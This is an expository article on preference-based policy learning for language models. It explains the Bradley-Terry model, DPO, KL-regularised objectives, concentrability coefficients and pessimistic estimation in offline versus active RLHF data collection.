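# Concentrability coefficients and active data collection in preference-based policy learning

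## Learning a policy from comparisons between responses

Preference-based policy learning trains a system on judgements of which of two outputs is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training stage in which developers adjust a large language model to the preferences of people who compare its answers. People can compare only the answers they are shown, so the source of those answers limits what the model can learn. Theorists express this limit as a concentrability coefficient, a factor by which error can grow when the answers in the data differ from those the desired policy would give. One proposed remedy is active data collection, in which the learner chooses what people compare.

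A prompt is the text a user gives a language model, and a response is the text the model returns. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response for each prompt. A language model is a policy because it produces a response by sampling one fragment of text after another from a probability distribution.

Preference training usually starts from an existing model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a three-step process in which developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences, and then optimise the model against those preferences. The model from the first step, usually produced by supervised fine-tuning on good example answers, is the reference policy, written π_ref. Developers use it to generate responses for people to compare, and later keep the trained policy close to it.

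*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on the answers of many models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. That judgement is a preference label, which does not record how much better GPT-4's answer was or whether either answer was good. Developers collect these labels because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

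### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn such labels into something a learner can maximise, most of the theory assumes a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x,y), and the chance that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

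The sigmoid function σ turns any difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. At a difference of 1, about 27 in every 100 labels favour the worse response, so a single label is weak evidence.

Labels of this kind depend only on reward differences, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change them. This is harmless, since such a shift also leaves the best policy unchanged under the objective described below, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Assuming a single hidden reward is more of a simplification. No reward function fits a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and annotators with different tastes may not share one.

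### Two routes from labels to a policy

The older method has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, which means they choose the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. If y_w is the preferred response in a labelled pair and y_l the rejected one, the fitted function maximises the sum of log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over all pairs. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

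Theoretical work often uses a simpler version in which the reward is linear, r(x,y) = ⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩, where φ(x,y) is a known vector of d features describing the prompt and response, and θ is an unknown vector of d weights. Fitting the reward then amounts to logistic regression on the differences φ(x,y_w) − φ(x,y_l). The labels give information about θ only in the directions in which the compared responses differ, so if no pair differs in a feature, its weight stays undetermined however many labels there are. In real models d is large. Liu, Shi and Sun list 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

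In the second stage developers optimise the policy against the fitted reward. Maximising that reward alone tends to go wrong, because the policy drifts towards responses unlike any in the data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

J_β(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts weight on responses that π_ref makes rare. The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

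π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* back into the objective. For any single prompt the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

The best policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that rises exponentially with reward, and the KL weight β sets how steep that rise is. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the better one has a reward higher by 1, and π_ref produces it 1% of the time. The best policy produces it 2.7% of the time with β = 1, 60% with β = 0.2, and 99.6% with β = 0.1. The smaller β is, the further the best policy can move from the reference. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on small β because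 only then can training bring out responses that the reference policy would hardly ever give. A response with probability zero under π_ref keeps probability zero at every β.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. They rearranged the formula for π* to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

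Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless for text. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) term cancels. Putting the policy under training, π, in the place of π* gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on the labels:

L_DPO(π) = −Σ log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

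Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly have the largest effect on the update. The procedure needs no reinforcement learning and, on a fixed dataset, no new responses during training.

DPO and the reward-model approach have the same target policy, π*, and both can use either an old dataset or new labels. The choice between them is therefore separate from the choice of where the responses come from.

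### Regret and the suboptimality gap

Two common measures of a data collection method are the suboptimality gap and regret. The suboptimality gap is the reward of the best policy minus the reward of the policy returned at the end, with the KL penalty included in both terms when the objective has one. Regret is the total reward lost relative to the best policy over all rounds of data collection. When a person is shown two responses in each round, *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the loss for that round as the reward of the best response minus the average reward of the two shown.

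*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) calls the gap "simple regret" and explains the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient given the wrong treatment is a loss, so regret is the right measure. A cosmetics firm testing face creams cares about the cream it eventually sells, and testing a poor formula along the way does it no more harm than testing a good one.

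When a company trains a language model by asking live users to choose between two answers, regret matters because both answers have to be decent. If paid annotators make the comparisons and only the final model reaches users, that model's suboptimality gap matters instead, and a bad response is worth showing whenever the learner can learn something from the label.

A learner with low regret can also achieve a small gap by returning one of the options it tried, picked at random in proportion to how often it tried each. Its expected gap is then its expected regret divided by the number of rounds. But Bubeck and colleagues also proved that low regret limits how fast the gap can shrink. For a finite set of options, if a method's regret grows only logarithmically, the best possible rate, its gap can shrink no faster than a power of the number of rounds, whereas trying every option equally often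 makes the gap shrink exponentially. This difference appears in the long run, and they found that low-regret methods can still achieve a smaller gap when there are few rounds. With text, nobody can try every response even once, so the long-run result may never apply.

Papers differ in how they name and measure the gap of the final policy. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) calls it "regret" and averages it over prompts, while some other papers use the gap on the worst prompt. A bound for the worst prompt also covers the average, but the reverse does not hold.

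### What the learner controls

A learner may control the prompts, the responses, and which pairs of responses go to an annotator, but in most practical pipelines it controls none of these. According to *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), the standard practice is for developers to pick prompts uniformly at random from a pool, generate two responses to each with the fine-tuned model, and send every pair for labelling.

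Researchers have relaxed each part of this setup. Das and colleagues let the learner choose the prompt and both responses. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) analyses a learner that chooses the prompt and one response and draws the other response at random. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024), the learner is given the prompt, picks two responses, and then decides whether to request a label for the pair.

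Most of the literature falls into three sampling regimes. Under fixed sampling, all the labelled responses come from one policy that never changes, normally π_ref. Annotators label the pairs once, and all training uses that dataset. Many papers call this the offline setting.

Under on-policy sampling, training starts from π_ref, and in each round the learner draws two responses from the current policy, obtains a label, and updates the policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study a version that updates the policy once after each batch of labels. Xie and colleagues call on-policy sampling passive exploration because nothing in the procedure favours informative responses. The term "on-policy" can be ambiguous, because the two-stage route also commonly uses a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates responses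 from the current policy. If only the reward model scores those responses and no annotator labels them, the preference data are still fixed.

Active querying adds a rule for choosing prompts, responses or pairs so that each label is as informative as possible. The change can be small. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems that each generate sixteen responses to every prompt from the current policy, which makes 120 possible pairs, and obtain a label for only one pair. The on-policy system picks its pair at random. The active system also trains an ensemble of 100 small reward networks and picks the pair on which their predictions of the winner vary most. The rule can also work through training instead of selection. For example, Xie and colleagues add a term to the DPO loss that pushes the policy towards responses it has not yet generated.

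Real projects mix the regimes. Meta's Llama 2 developers started from 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them while adding new ones, as Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. Their own method draws the two responses in a pair from different policies. The first policy is the learner's best guess so far. The second is chosen to make the comparison informative, and the quality of its responses does not matter because only the first policy's gap counts.

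### Labels, generated responses and notation

Preference labels and generated responses are separate expenses. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at about $1 to more than $10, and that of a label from an AI judge at under one cent. Generating a response takes only computing time. Foster and colleagues count queries to the source of feedback separately from samples drawn from a model, and they observe that feedback is usually scarcer.

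Active methods often generate more responses in order to use fewer labels. Simple on-policy DPO generates two responses for each label. The active system of Asghari and colleagues generates 32. It chooses a pair to label from the first 16, then generates another 16 for a new prompt and uses them in training without a label. In papers, "sample-efficient" generally means that a method needs few labels, but the method may require much more computation.

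The notation below is consistent, but the papers use different symbols, especially for the KL weight. Kim and colleagues write it as γ, Xiong and colleagues as η, and Liu, Shi and Sun as τ.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, y | a prompt and a response to it |
| π_ref | the reference policy (π₀ in some papers) |
| π* | the best policy under the objective in use |
| r(x,y) | the hidden reward of response y to prompt x |
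| β | the KL weight; a small β allows large departures from π_ref |
| n or T | the number of labels: n for a fixed dataset, T when they arrive over rounds |
| d | the feature dimension, the number of unknown weights in a linear reward |
| R_max | the reward range; rewards lie between 0 and R_max |
| ε | the target error, the largest suboptimality gap one will accept |

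## What a concentrability coefficient measures and why it can be infinite

Under fixed sampling, the reward model is trained on responses from π_ref but used to evaluate a policy that responds differently. The concentrability coefficient bounds how much larger the model's error can be on that policy's responses than on π_ref's.

### Moving an error between distributions

Let e(x,y) = r̂(x,y) − r(x,y) be the error of a fitted reward r̂ on one response. Training keeps the mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, E_ref[e²], small. The performance of a policy π depends instead on E_π|e|, the average size of the error on its own responses. To connect the two, let C be the largest value that the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) takes for any prompt and response. For each prompt,

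E_π[e²] = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] · e(x,y)² ≤ C · E_ref[e²].

The average size of a quantity never exceeds the square root of its mean square, so

E_π|e| ≤ √(E_π[e²]) ≤ √(C · E_ref[e²]).

The same argument works for any function and any two distributions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) states it as a general lemma.

Suppose π_ref answers a prompt with A 99% of the time and with B 1% of the time, and the reward model is exactly right about A but wrong by 1 about B. Its mean squared error under π_ref is 0.01, but its error on the answers of a policy that always chooses B is 1. The coefficient for that policy is 1/0.01 = 100, so the bound is √(100 × 0.01) = 1, which equals the actual error. If the model were instead wrong by 0.1 about both responses, the mean squared error and the bound would be unchanged, but the error on the policy's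 answers would be only 0.1. The bound is larger than the error in this second case because it has to cover the worst case, where all the error is on B.

### From reward error to the suboptimality gap

Suppose the learner returns π̂, the policy that maximises the fitted reward. Write J for a policy's value under the true reward and Ĵ for its value under the fitted one. The gap then splits into three parts:

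J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximises Ĵ. The outer brackets are the average reward errors under π* and π̂, since any KL penalty in the objective is the same in J and Ĵ and cancels. If C bounds the probability ratio for both policies, the gap is at most 2√(C · E_ref[e²]).

The size of E_ref[e²] depends on the number of labels n and on how many reward functions the learner considers. Take a finite class of candidates that includes the true reward. The chance that a badly wrong candidate fits the labels as well as the true one shrinks exponentially as n grows. The learner has to rule out all the wrong candidates at once, so the number of labels it needs grows with the logarithm of the class size. The mean squared error is then of order log(class size)/n, which gives

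gap ≲ √(C · log(class size)/n).

The symbol ≲ omits constants, the range of the rewards, and a factor for the sigmoid's flatness, which makes the exact size of a large reward difference hard to estimate from labels. For rewards that are linear in d features, the class is infinite, but d replaces the logarithm, up to smaller terms.

To reach a target error ε, the learner needs about C · log(N)/ε² labels, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 690 labels when C is 1 and about 6.9 million when C is 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

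### Origins in reinforcement learning

The coefficient is older than RLHF and comes from batch reinforcement learning, in which a learner estimates the long-run value of actions from a fixed log of past decisions. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019), which spells the term "concentratability", credits the original definition to a 2003 paper by Rémi Munos.

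The classical theory of these problems needed a limit on the largest error at any state and action, but regression controls only the average error on the data. The concentrability coefficient let theorists work with that average. A standard reference for the assumption that the coefficient is finite is Munos and Csaba Szepesvári's 2008 analysis of fitted value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly fits a value function by regression. Chen and Jiang later simplified the definition. They require that no policy, after any number of steps, reaches a state and action with more than C times its probability in the data. They also improved the rate at which the error shrinks with the number of samples n, from n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/2), though their result is for finite function classes and Munos and Szepesvári's is for infinite ones.

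Chen and Jiang then showed that well-chosen data cannot always keep C small. Their counterexample is a tree with a fixed number of branches at each of H steps. Every leaf gives a reward with probability one half, except for one leaf that gives it slightly more often. Finding that leaf takes a number of samples proportional to the number of leaves, which is exponential in H, even if the learner chooses where to sample. The coefficient therefore depends on the environment as well as on the data. Generated text has the same branching structure, since each response is a path of tokens (the fragments of text a language model produces) and two different paths never merge. With only two options per token, there are about a million possible 20-token responses.

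In other environments, a small number of hidden states lies behind rich observations, such as the squares of a grid seen through camera images. Chen and Jiang showed that some data distribution then achieves a finite coefficient, equal to the number of hidden states times the number of actions. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the smallest coefficient that any data distribution can achieve, under the name coverability.

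### Versions of the coefficient

The bound on the gap needs C to cover both π̂ and π*. Because π̂ is unknown before training, early results required a bounded ratio for every policy the learner might return, a requirement that later definitions relax.

| Version | Quantity that must be bounded |
|---|---|
| All-policy | the largest ratio π/π_ref over all responses and all policies π |
| KL-ball | the same ratio, but only for policies within a set KL divergence of π_ref |
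| Single-policy, whole-response | the largest ratio π*/π_ref over all responses |
| Single-policy, per-step | the largest ratio between the chances that π* and π_ref reach a state and action at a given step |
| Feature-covariance | the smallest C for which V(π*) ≤ C · V(π_ref), where V is the covariance of the response features |

The table lists the requirements from strongest to weakest, provided that π* lies inside the KL ball. The per-step and feature-covariance coefficients are never larger than the whole-response coefficient, but neither is always smaller than the other.

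All-policy coverage is very demanding for text. It has to hold for the policy that always gives the least likely response, so the coefficient is one divided by the smallest probability that π_ref assigns to any response. That is at least the number of possible responses. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) shows that this requirement can be stricter than necessary, using a choice between two options where the data mostly contain the good one. If the good option makes up 99% of the data, finding it is easy, but the all-policy coefficient is 100 because some policy picks the bad option. The single-policy coefficient for the policy that picks the good option is 1/0.99, or about 1.01.

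Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use KL-ball coverage, which suits RLHF because the KL penalty keeps the trained policy near π_ref. They point out that a small KL divergence permits a very large probability ratio, since the divergence is an average and the coefficient is a maximum. For example, a policy can give one response 10% of the time, about 22,000 times as often as π_ref does, while its KL divergence from π_ref stays below 1.

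Single-policy coverage concerns only the policy the learner wants to match. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the single-policy coefficient is never below 1 and approaches 1 when the data resemble the behaviour of the best policy. A learner that relies on single-policy coverage needs pessimism, which means lowering its estimates for options that the data cover poorly. Jiang and Xie explain that a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the data cover well, so a dataset that misses the best policy may still support learning a good one.

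An example from Jiang and Xie with one state and two actions shows the difference between per-step and whole-response coverage. Suppose each sequence in the data consists of 20 uniformly random choices, and the target policy always takes the first action. At each step, that action has probability 1 under the target policy and 1/2 in the data, so the per-step coefficient is 2. The full sequence of 20 first actions has probability 1 under the target policy and 1/2²⁰ in the data, so the coefficient for whole sequences is about 1.05 million. A learner that sees a reward after each step needs only per-step coverage, because every sequence passes through the same state.

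Preference labels usually apply to complete sequences. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues proved in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a bounded per-step coefficient is not always enough with such labels. They constructed problems with a per-step coefficient of 2 in which the expected gap stays above a fixed constant however many comparisons the learner has. This result does not apply to every problem with feedback on whole sequences. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a 2025 method that converts outcome data into estimated rewards for each step, with a loss of accuracy that depends on the per-step coefficient.

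For language models, the per-step and whole-response coefficients are equal if the state is the prompt plus every token so far, because the state and action at the last step together contain the entire response. Per-step coverage helps only when different histories lead to the same state.

### Coverage through features

The versions based on probability ratios treat each response as unrelated to the others. Feature-covariance coverage accounts for the fact that a reward model generalises, so a label on one response can improve its predictions for others. Kim and colleagues define V(π) as the covariance matrix of the feature vector φ(x,y) when π produces the responses, measured around the average for each prompt. The matrix inequality V(π*) ≤ C · V(π_ref) means that in every direction of feature space, the variance of the features under π* is at most C times their variance under π_ref.

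This coefficient never exceeds the largest probability ratio. The variance under π* is the mean squared distance from π*'s own average, and measuring from π_ref's average instead cannot decrease it. The mean squared distance from π_ref's average under π* is at most the largest probability ratio times the variance under π_ref.

The feature-covariance coefficient can also be far smaller than the probability ratio. Suppose that π_ref always uses British spelling, a target policy always uses American spelling, and both cite a source in half of their answers. If the two spellings always produce different texts, π_ref never gives any of the target's responses, and the probability ratio is infinite. But if the reward depends only on whether the answer cites a source, that feature has a variance of 0.25 under both policies, so the feature-covariance coefficient is 1 and the learner can learn all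 it needs to know about American answers from labels on British ones.

This conclusion depends on the features being right. If annotators also care about spelling, the reward has a second feature, which never varies in the data. The coefficient for the true features would be infinite if the target policy varied its spelling.

Features can even let a learner identify a best response that nobody has labelled. In an example from Song and colleagues, three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the labels compare only the first two. The features change by (−½, ½) from the first response to the second, and by the same amount from the second to the third. If the labels show that the second is one point better than the first, a linear reward implies that the third is one point better than the second.

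Song and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 100 responses and 16 features, using 10,000 labelled pairs from the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and training with a separate reward model raised the best response's probability, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. They then ran DPO on 500 responses that shared no features, with labels for only half of them. Probability moved to the unlabelled responses, although the data contained no information about which of those were good. These problems are tiny and their features are known exactly, whereas nobody knows which features would make human judgements linear for a real language model.

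The covariance version has a technical limit, because it measures how much the features vary and ignores their average. If π* always gave the same response, V(π*) would be zero and so would the coefficient, even if that response were unlike anything in the data. Kim and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the features vary by some minimum amount in every direction under π*. Jiang and Xie describe an alternative based on the average:

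C_avg = E_π[φ]ᵀ Σ⁻¹ E_π[φ], where Σ = E_ref[φφᵀ].

Here the data need to cover only the direction of the target policy's average feature vector. This is enough to estimate the policy's value, but not to guarantee an accurate reward estimate for each response.

### Why comparisons need coverage of reward differences

The derivation above included every error in r̂, even a constant shift across all responses to a prompt. Such a shift affects neither the labels nor the best policy, so a useful coefficient for preference data must not depend on it.

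Zhan and colleagues therefore define their coefficient on pairs of responses. Let Δ(y) = r(y) − r̂(y) be the error of a candidate reward function r̂ on response y, leaving out the prompt for brevity. The coefficient is based on a fraction. Its numerator is the average of Δ(y) − Δ(z), with y drawn from the target policy and z from a comparison distribution. Its denominator is the root mean square of the same difference over the labelled pairs. The coefficient is the largest value of this fraction over all candidates, or zero if that value is negative. A constant added to every reward cancels in both the numerator and the denominator. When z comes from the distribution of one of the labelled responses, the coefficient is at most √C, where C is the whole-response ratio. If the target policy and the comparison distribution are identical, the coefficient is zero, since the errors on y and z cancel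 on average.

The comparison distribution also makes the bound tighter. The gap involves the difference Δ(y) − Δ(y′), with y from π* and y′ from the learned policy. If both labelled responses come from π_ref, each half of this pair can be C times as likely as in the data, and the pair as a whole C² times as likely. Song and colleagues' bound for DPO takes this route, so it contains C where the earlier bound had √C. Adding a third response z from π_ref avoids the extra factor:

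Δ(y) − Δ(y′) = [Δ(y) − Δ(z)] + [Δ(z) − Δ(y′)].

Each bracket contains only one response that does not come from π_ref, so each contributes √C.

With linear rewards, the same idea means subtracting a fixed vector from the target's features. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) uses an example with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison between them gives the difference (0, 1) or its negative, so the labels give no information about the weight of the first feature. If the target policy always takes the first action, its feature vector is (1, 1). The data do not cover the first component of this vector, so the coefficient is infinite without regularisation. But the first feature cannot affect the choice, because it has the same value for both actions. Subtracting (1, 0) from the target's features leaves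 (0, 1), and the coefficient falls to 1.

In some problems the learner must also learn how its environment responds to actions. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound for this case with separate coefficients for the environment model and the reward model. More preference labels reduce only the reward model's part of the bound. Text generation has no environment term, because choosing a token just adds it to the response.

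### How the coefficient becomes large

A good response may be rare under π_ref. Suppose the best response to a prompt has probability 0.0001 under π_ref and the target policy always gives it. The coefficient is then 10,000. If developers collect 1,000 pairs for this prompt, sampled from π_ref, the chance that at least one of the 2,000 responses is the best one is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. In the other 82% of cases, the data contain no direct evidence about it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 15,000 pairs for this prompt alone. Each appearance yields one noisy label, so an accurate estimate takes many more appearances.

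Small per-token differences also multiply over the length of a response. If a policy makes each token 1.1 times as likely as π_ref does, a 200-token response becomes 1.1²⁰⁰ times as likely, or about 190 million times. At 400 tokens, the factor is the square of that number. Jiang and Xie observe that the product stays moderate only if the ratio at each step is 1 + O(1/H), where H is the number of steps. A ratio of 1.005 over 200 tokens multiplies to about 2.7. These examples assume that the ratio is high at every token. Most responses would have much smaller ratios, because tokens that become less likely offset those that become more likely, but the most extreme response determines the coefficient.

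The KL penalty does limit the ratio, though often at an enormous value. The formula for the best regularised policy gives

π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x) ≤ exp(R_max/β),

because rewards between 0 and R_max make Z(x) at least 1. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is e²⁰, or about 490 million. A β of 0.5 would bring it down to about 7.4, but would also keep the best policy close to π_ref.

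The actual ratio may be well below this limit, since it also cannot exceed one divided by the response's probability under π_ref. A response with probability 1% has a ratio of at most 100, whatever β is. But ratios near the limit can matter in practice. Suppose one response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and π_ref produces the good response with probability e⁻²⁰. With β = 0.05, the best policy produces it about half the time, a ratio of roughly 240 million.

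Features do not always prevent this growth. If each response has its own feature, a label on one response gives the learner no information about the others. Kim and colleagues constructed such a problem, in which feature-covariance coverage grows roughly as e^R, where R limits the total size of the policy's weights. They note that the coefficient may be much smaller for policies with shared features and may grow only as a power of R.

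### Responses the reference policy never produces

If π_ref gives a response probability zero and the target policy gives it any positive probability, the ratio is infinite. Two reward functions can then assign the same rewards to every response in the data but completely different rewards to the missing one. Both fit any set of labels equally well, so more data from π_ref cannot help tell them apart. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) concludes that an infinite coefficient makes reliable improvement impossible without further assumptions. Shared features are one such assumption.

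A language model gives every token a positive probability, so exact zeros usually come from the sampling procedure. Developers often sample only from the most likely tokens at each step, which gives probability zero to every response that contains any other token. A response with a tiny positive probability, such as 10⁻⁵⁰, will also be missing from any dataset of realistic size, even though its coefficient may be finite.

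Whether the coefficient for π* is infinite also depends on the objective. With a KL penalty, π* never gives a response that π_ref cannot produce, so the ratio is always finite. If the best answer is such a response, a learner can achieve a gap of zero without ever showing it to users. Without the penalty, the missing answer counts towards the gap and the coefficient is infinite.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

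A trained policy can be good even when the coefficient is large, because the coefficient is only a factor in an upper bound on the error. The actual error may be far smaller if the reward model generalises well or if its mistakes are on responses that the policy rarely gives. Developers usually cannot measure the coefficient. They can calculate π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for any particular response when they have both models, but they cannot search all possible responses for the maximum, and they do not know π*.

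A small coefficient does not always guarantee success. In reinforcement learning over many steps, Chen and Jiang conjectured that good coverage is not enough even when the learner's function class contains the true value function. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) confirmed that efficient learning from fixed data needs either stricter coverage conditions or stronger assumptions about the functions. The derivation for text avoids this problem by treating a complete response as a single choice, which makes fitting the reward an ordinary supervised task.

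The coefficient also appears in lower bounds, which limit how well any method can do with the same data. Zhan and colleagues show that, for any method using N comparisons, some problem with a whole-response coefficient of at most C has an expected gap of order √((C − 1)/N) once N is large. This nearly matches the upper bound's dependence on C and N, so no algorithm can remove the coefficient for the entire class. When C is 1, the lower bound disappears because the data come from the best policy and the learner can copy it. Kim and colleagues prove a related lower bound for preference data from a fixed initial policy, using feature coverage in place of the probability ratio. Both results concern the hardest problem in a class, so an individual problem with a large coefficient may still be easy.

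## The case for fixed data from a reference policy

Labelling once has practical advantages that coverage bounds don't measure. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and Zhan and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both give these as reasons to work with preference data collected in advance. With a fixed reference policy, developers can generate all the responses in one run and send every pair to annotators at the same time. A learner that updates between batches has to wait for each batch to be labelled. If a batch takes a week, ten rounds take ten weeks, while a single large batch can take one week if there are enough annotators.

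A fixed dataset is also easier to audit. Developers can look for careless annotators, remove their labels and refit the reward. When the learner updates during collection, an early bad label may have changed which responses it generated later, so deleting that label does not recover the data the learner would otherwise have collected.

Finally, many teams can use the same labels. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, and Song and colleagues both tested new training methods on TL;DR, a 2020 set of human judgements on summaries. But reuse changes the coverage. TL;DR is older than the Pythia language models that both teams trained, so its summaries came from other sources, and the relevant coefficient compares the target policy with those sources instead of with π_ref.

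None of this helps if the labels contain too little information. According to the theory of learning from fixed data, they contain enough when π_ref covers one good policy and the learner is cautious about responses it has rarely seen.

### Why the best-fitting reward can mislead

The standard approach fits a reward by maximum likelihood and then chooses the policy with the highest fitted reward. Suppose annotators compare several responses with the same baseline response. Response A wins 700 of its 1,000 comparisons, while response B appears only twice and wins both times. The maximum likelihood estimate of A's advantage in reward is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. For B it is infinite, or the highest value the learner allows, so the learner returns B. But a response only as good as the baseline wins both of its comparisons a quarter of the time, so among twenty such responses, about five would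 have a perfect record.

Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that this problem can persist however much data there is. In their example, which has linear rewards and four responses, the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected suboptimality gap of at least 0.1 for any number of labels n above one. The data cover the best policy well, and a more cautious method achieves a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n on the same labels.

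### Pessimism step by step

The cautious method is pessimism, which judges each policy by the lowest reward it could plausibly have. For linear rewards, let Σ_D be the average of (φ₁ − φ₀)(φ₁ − φ₀)ᵀ over the labelled pairs, where φ₁ and φ₀ are the features of the two responses. The algorithm of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao has four steps:

1. Fit the reward weights by maximum likelihood, which gives an estimate θ̂.
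2. Build a confidence set of all weights θ for which √((θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ_D (θ − θ̂)) is at most w. The width w is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n), and the true weights lie in the set with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. For each policy, find the lowest expected reward that any θ in the set gives it.
4. Return the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

The confidence set is narrow in directions where the labelled responses often differed and wide where they seldom did. If they never differed in some direction, the algorithm adds a small constant to the diagonal of Σ_D to keep the set bounded. The minimum in the third step has an explicit formula:

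J_low(π) = θ̂ᵀu_π − w · √(u_πᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ u_π), where u_π = E_π[φ] − v.

The first term is the policy's estimated reward, and the second is a penalty that grows as the policy moves towards features the data cover poorly. The expression includes the fixed vector v because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

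In the example with A and B, the 95% lower confidence limit on the chance of beating the baseline is about 0.68 for A and about 0.22 for B. These limits correspond to reward advantages of 0.74 and −1.24, so a pessimistic learner returns A. This choice may be wrong because B could be excellent, but the data contain no good evidence that it is.

A short chain of inequalities shows why pessimism needs only single-policy coverage. Measure the true reward J relative to v as well, which leaves the gap between any two policies unchanged. If the true weights are in the confidence set, then

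J(π̂) ≥ J_low(π̂) ≥ J_low(π*) ≥ J(π*) − 2w · √(u_*ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ u_*),

where u_* is u_π for the best policy. The first inequality holds because the lowest plausible value cannot exceed the true one. The second holds because π̂ has the highest J_low of any policy. For the third, the true weights and the worst-case weights are each within w of θ̂, so the two values of π* differ by at most 2w times the coverage of π*. The coverage of π̂ never appears. A learner that simply maximises the fitted reward has no such protection, because it may choose a policy precisely because its reward is overestimated.

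The same argument works with any other well-covered policy in place of π*. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also proved a lower bound that matches their guarantee up to a constant factor, so no method can have a better worst-case rate on problems with the same coverage.

Zhan and colleagues extended pessimism to rewards that need not be linear. Their confidence set contains every reward function whose log-likelihood on the labels is close to the maximum. For each policy, the learner computes the policy's reward minus that of a comparison distribution under every reward function in the set, and takes the lowest difference. It then picks the policy for which this lowest difference is highest. If the comparison distribution is the one that produced the labelled responses, the coefficient for the policy that produced them is zero, so with high probability the returned policy is at least as good as that policy.

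The number of labels in the bound also grows with κ², where κ is one divided by the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward differences. With rewards between 0 and 1, κ is about 5.1 and κ² about 26. With rewards between 0 and 5, κ is about 150 and κ² about 22,600. κ grows because the sigmoid is flatter at large reward differences, and good coverage does not remove this factor.

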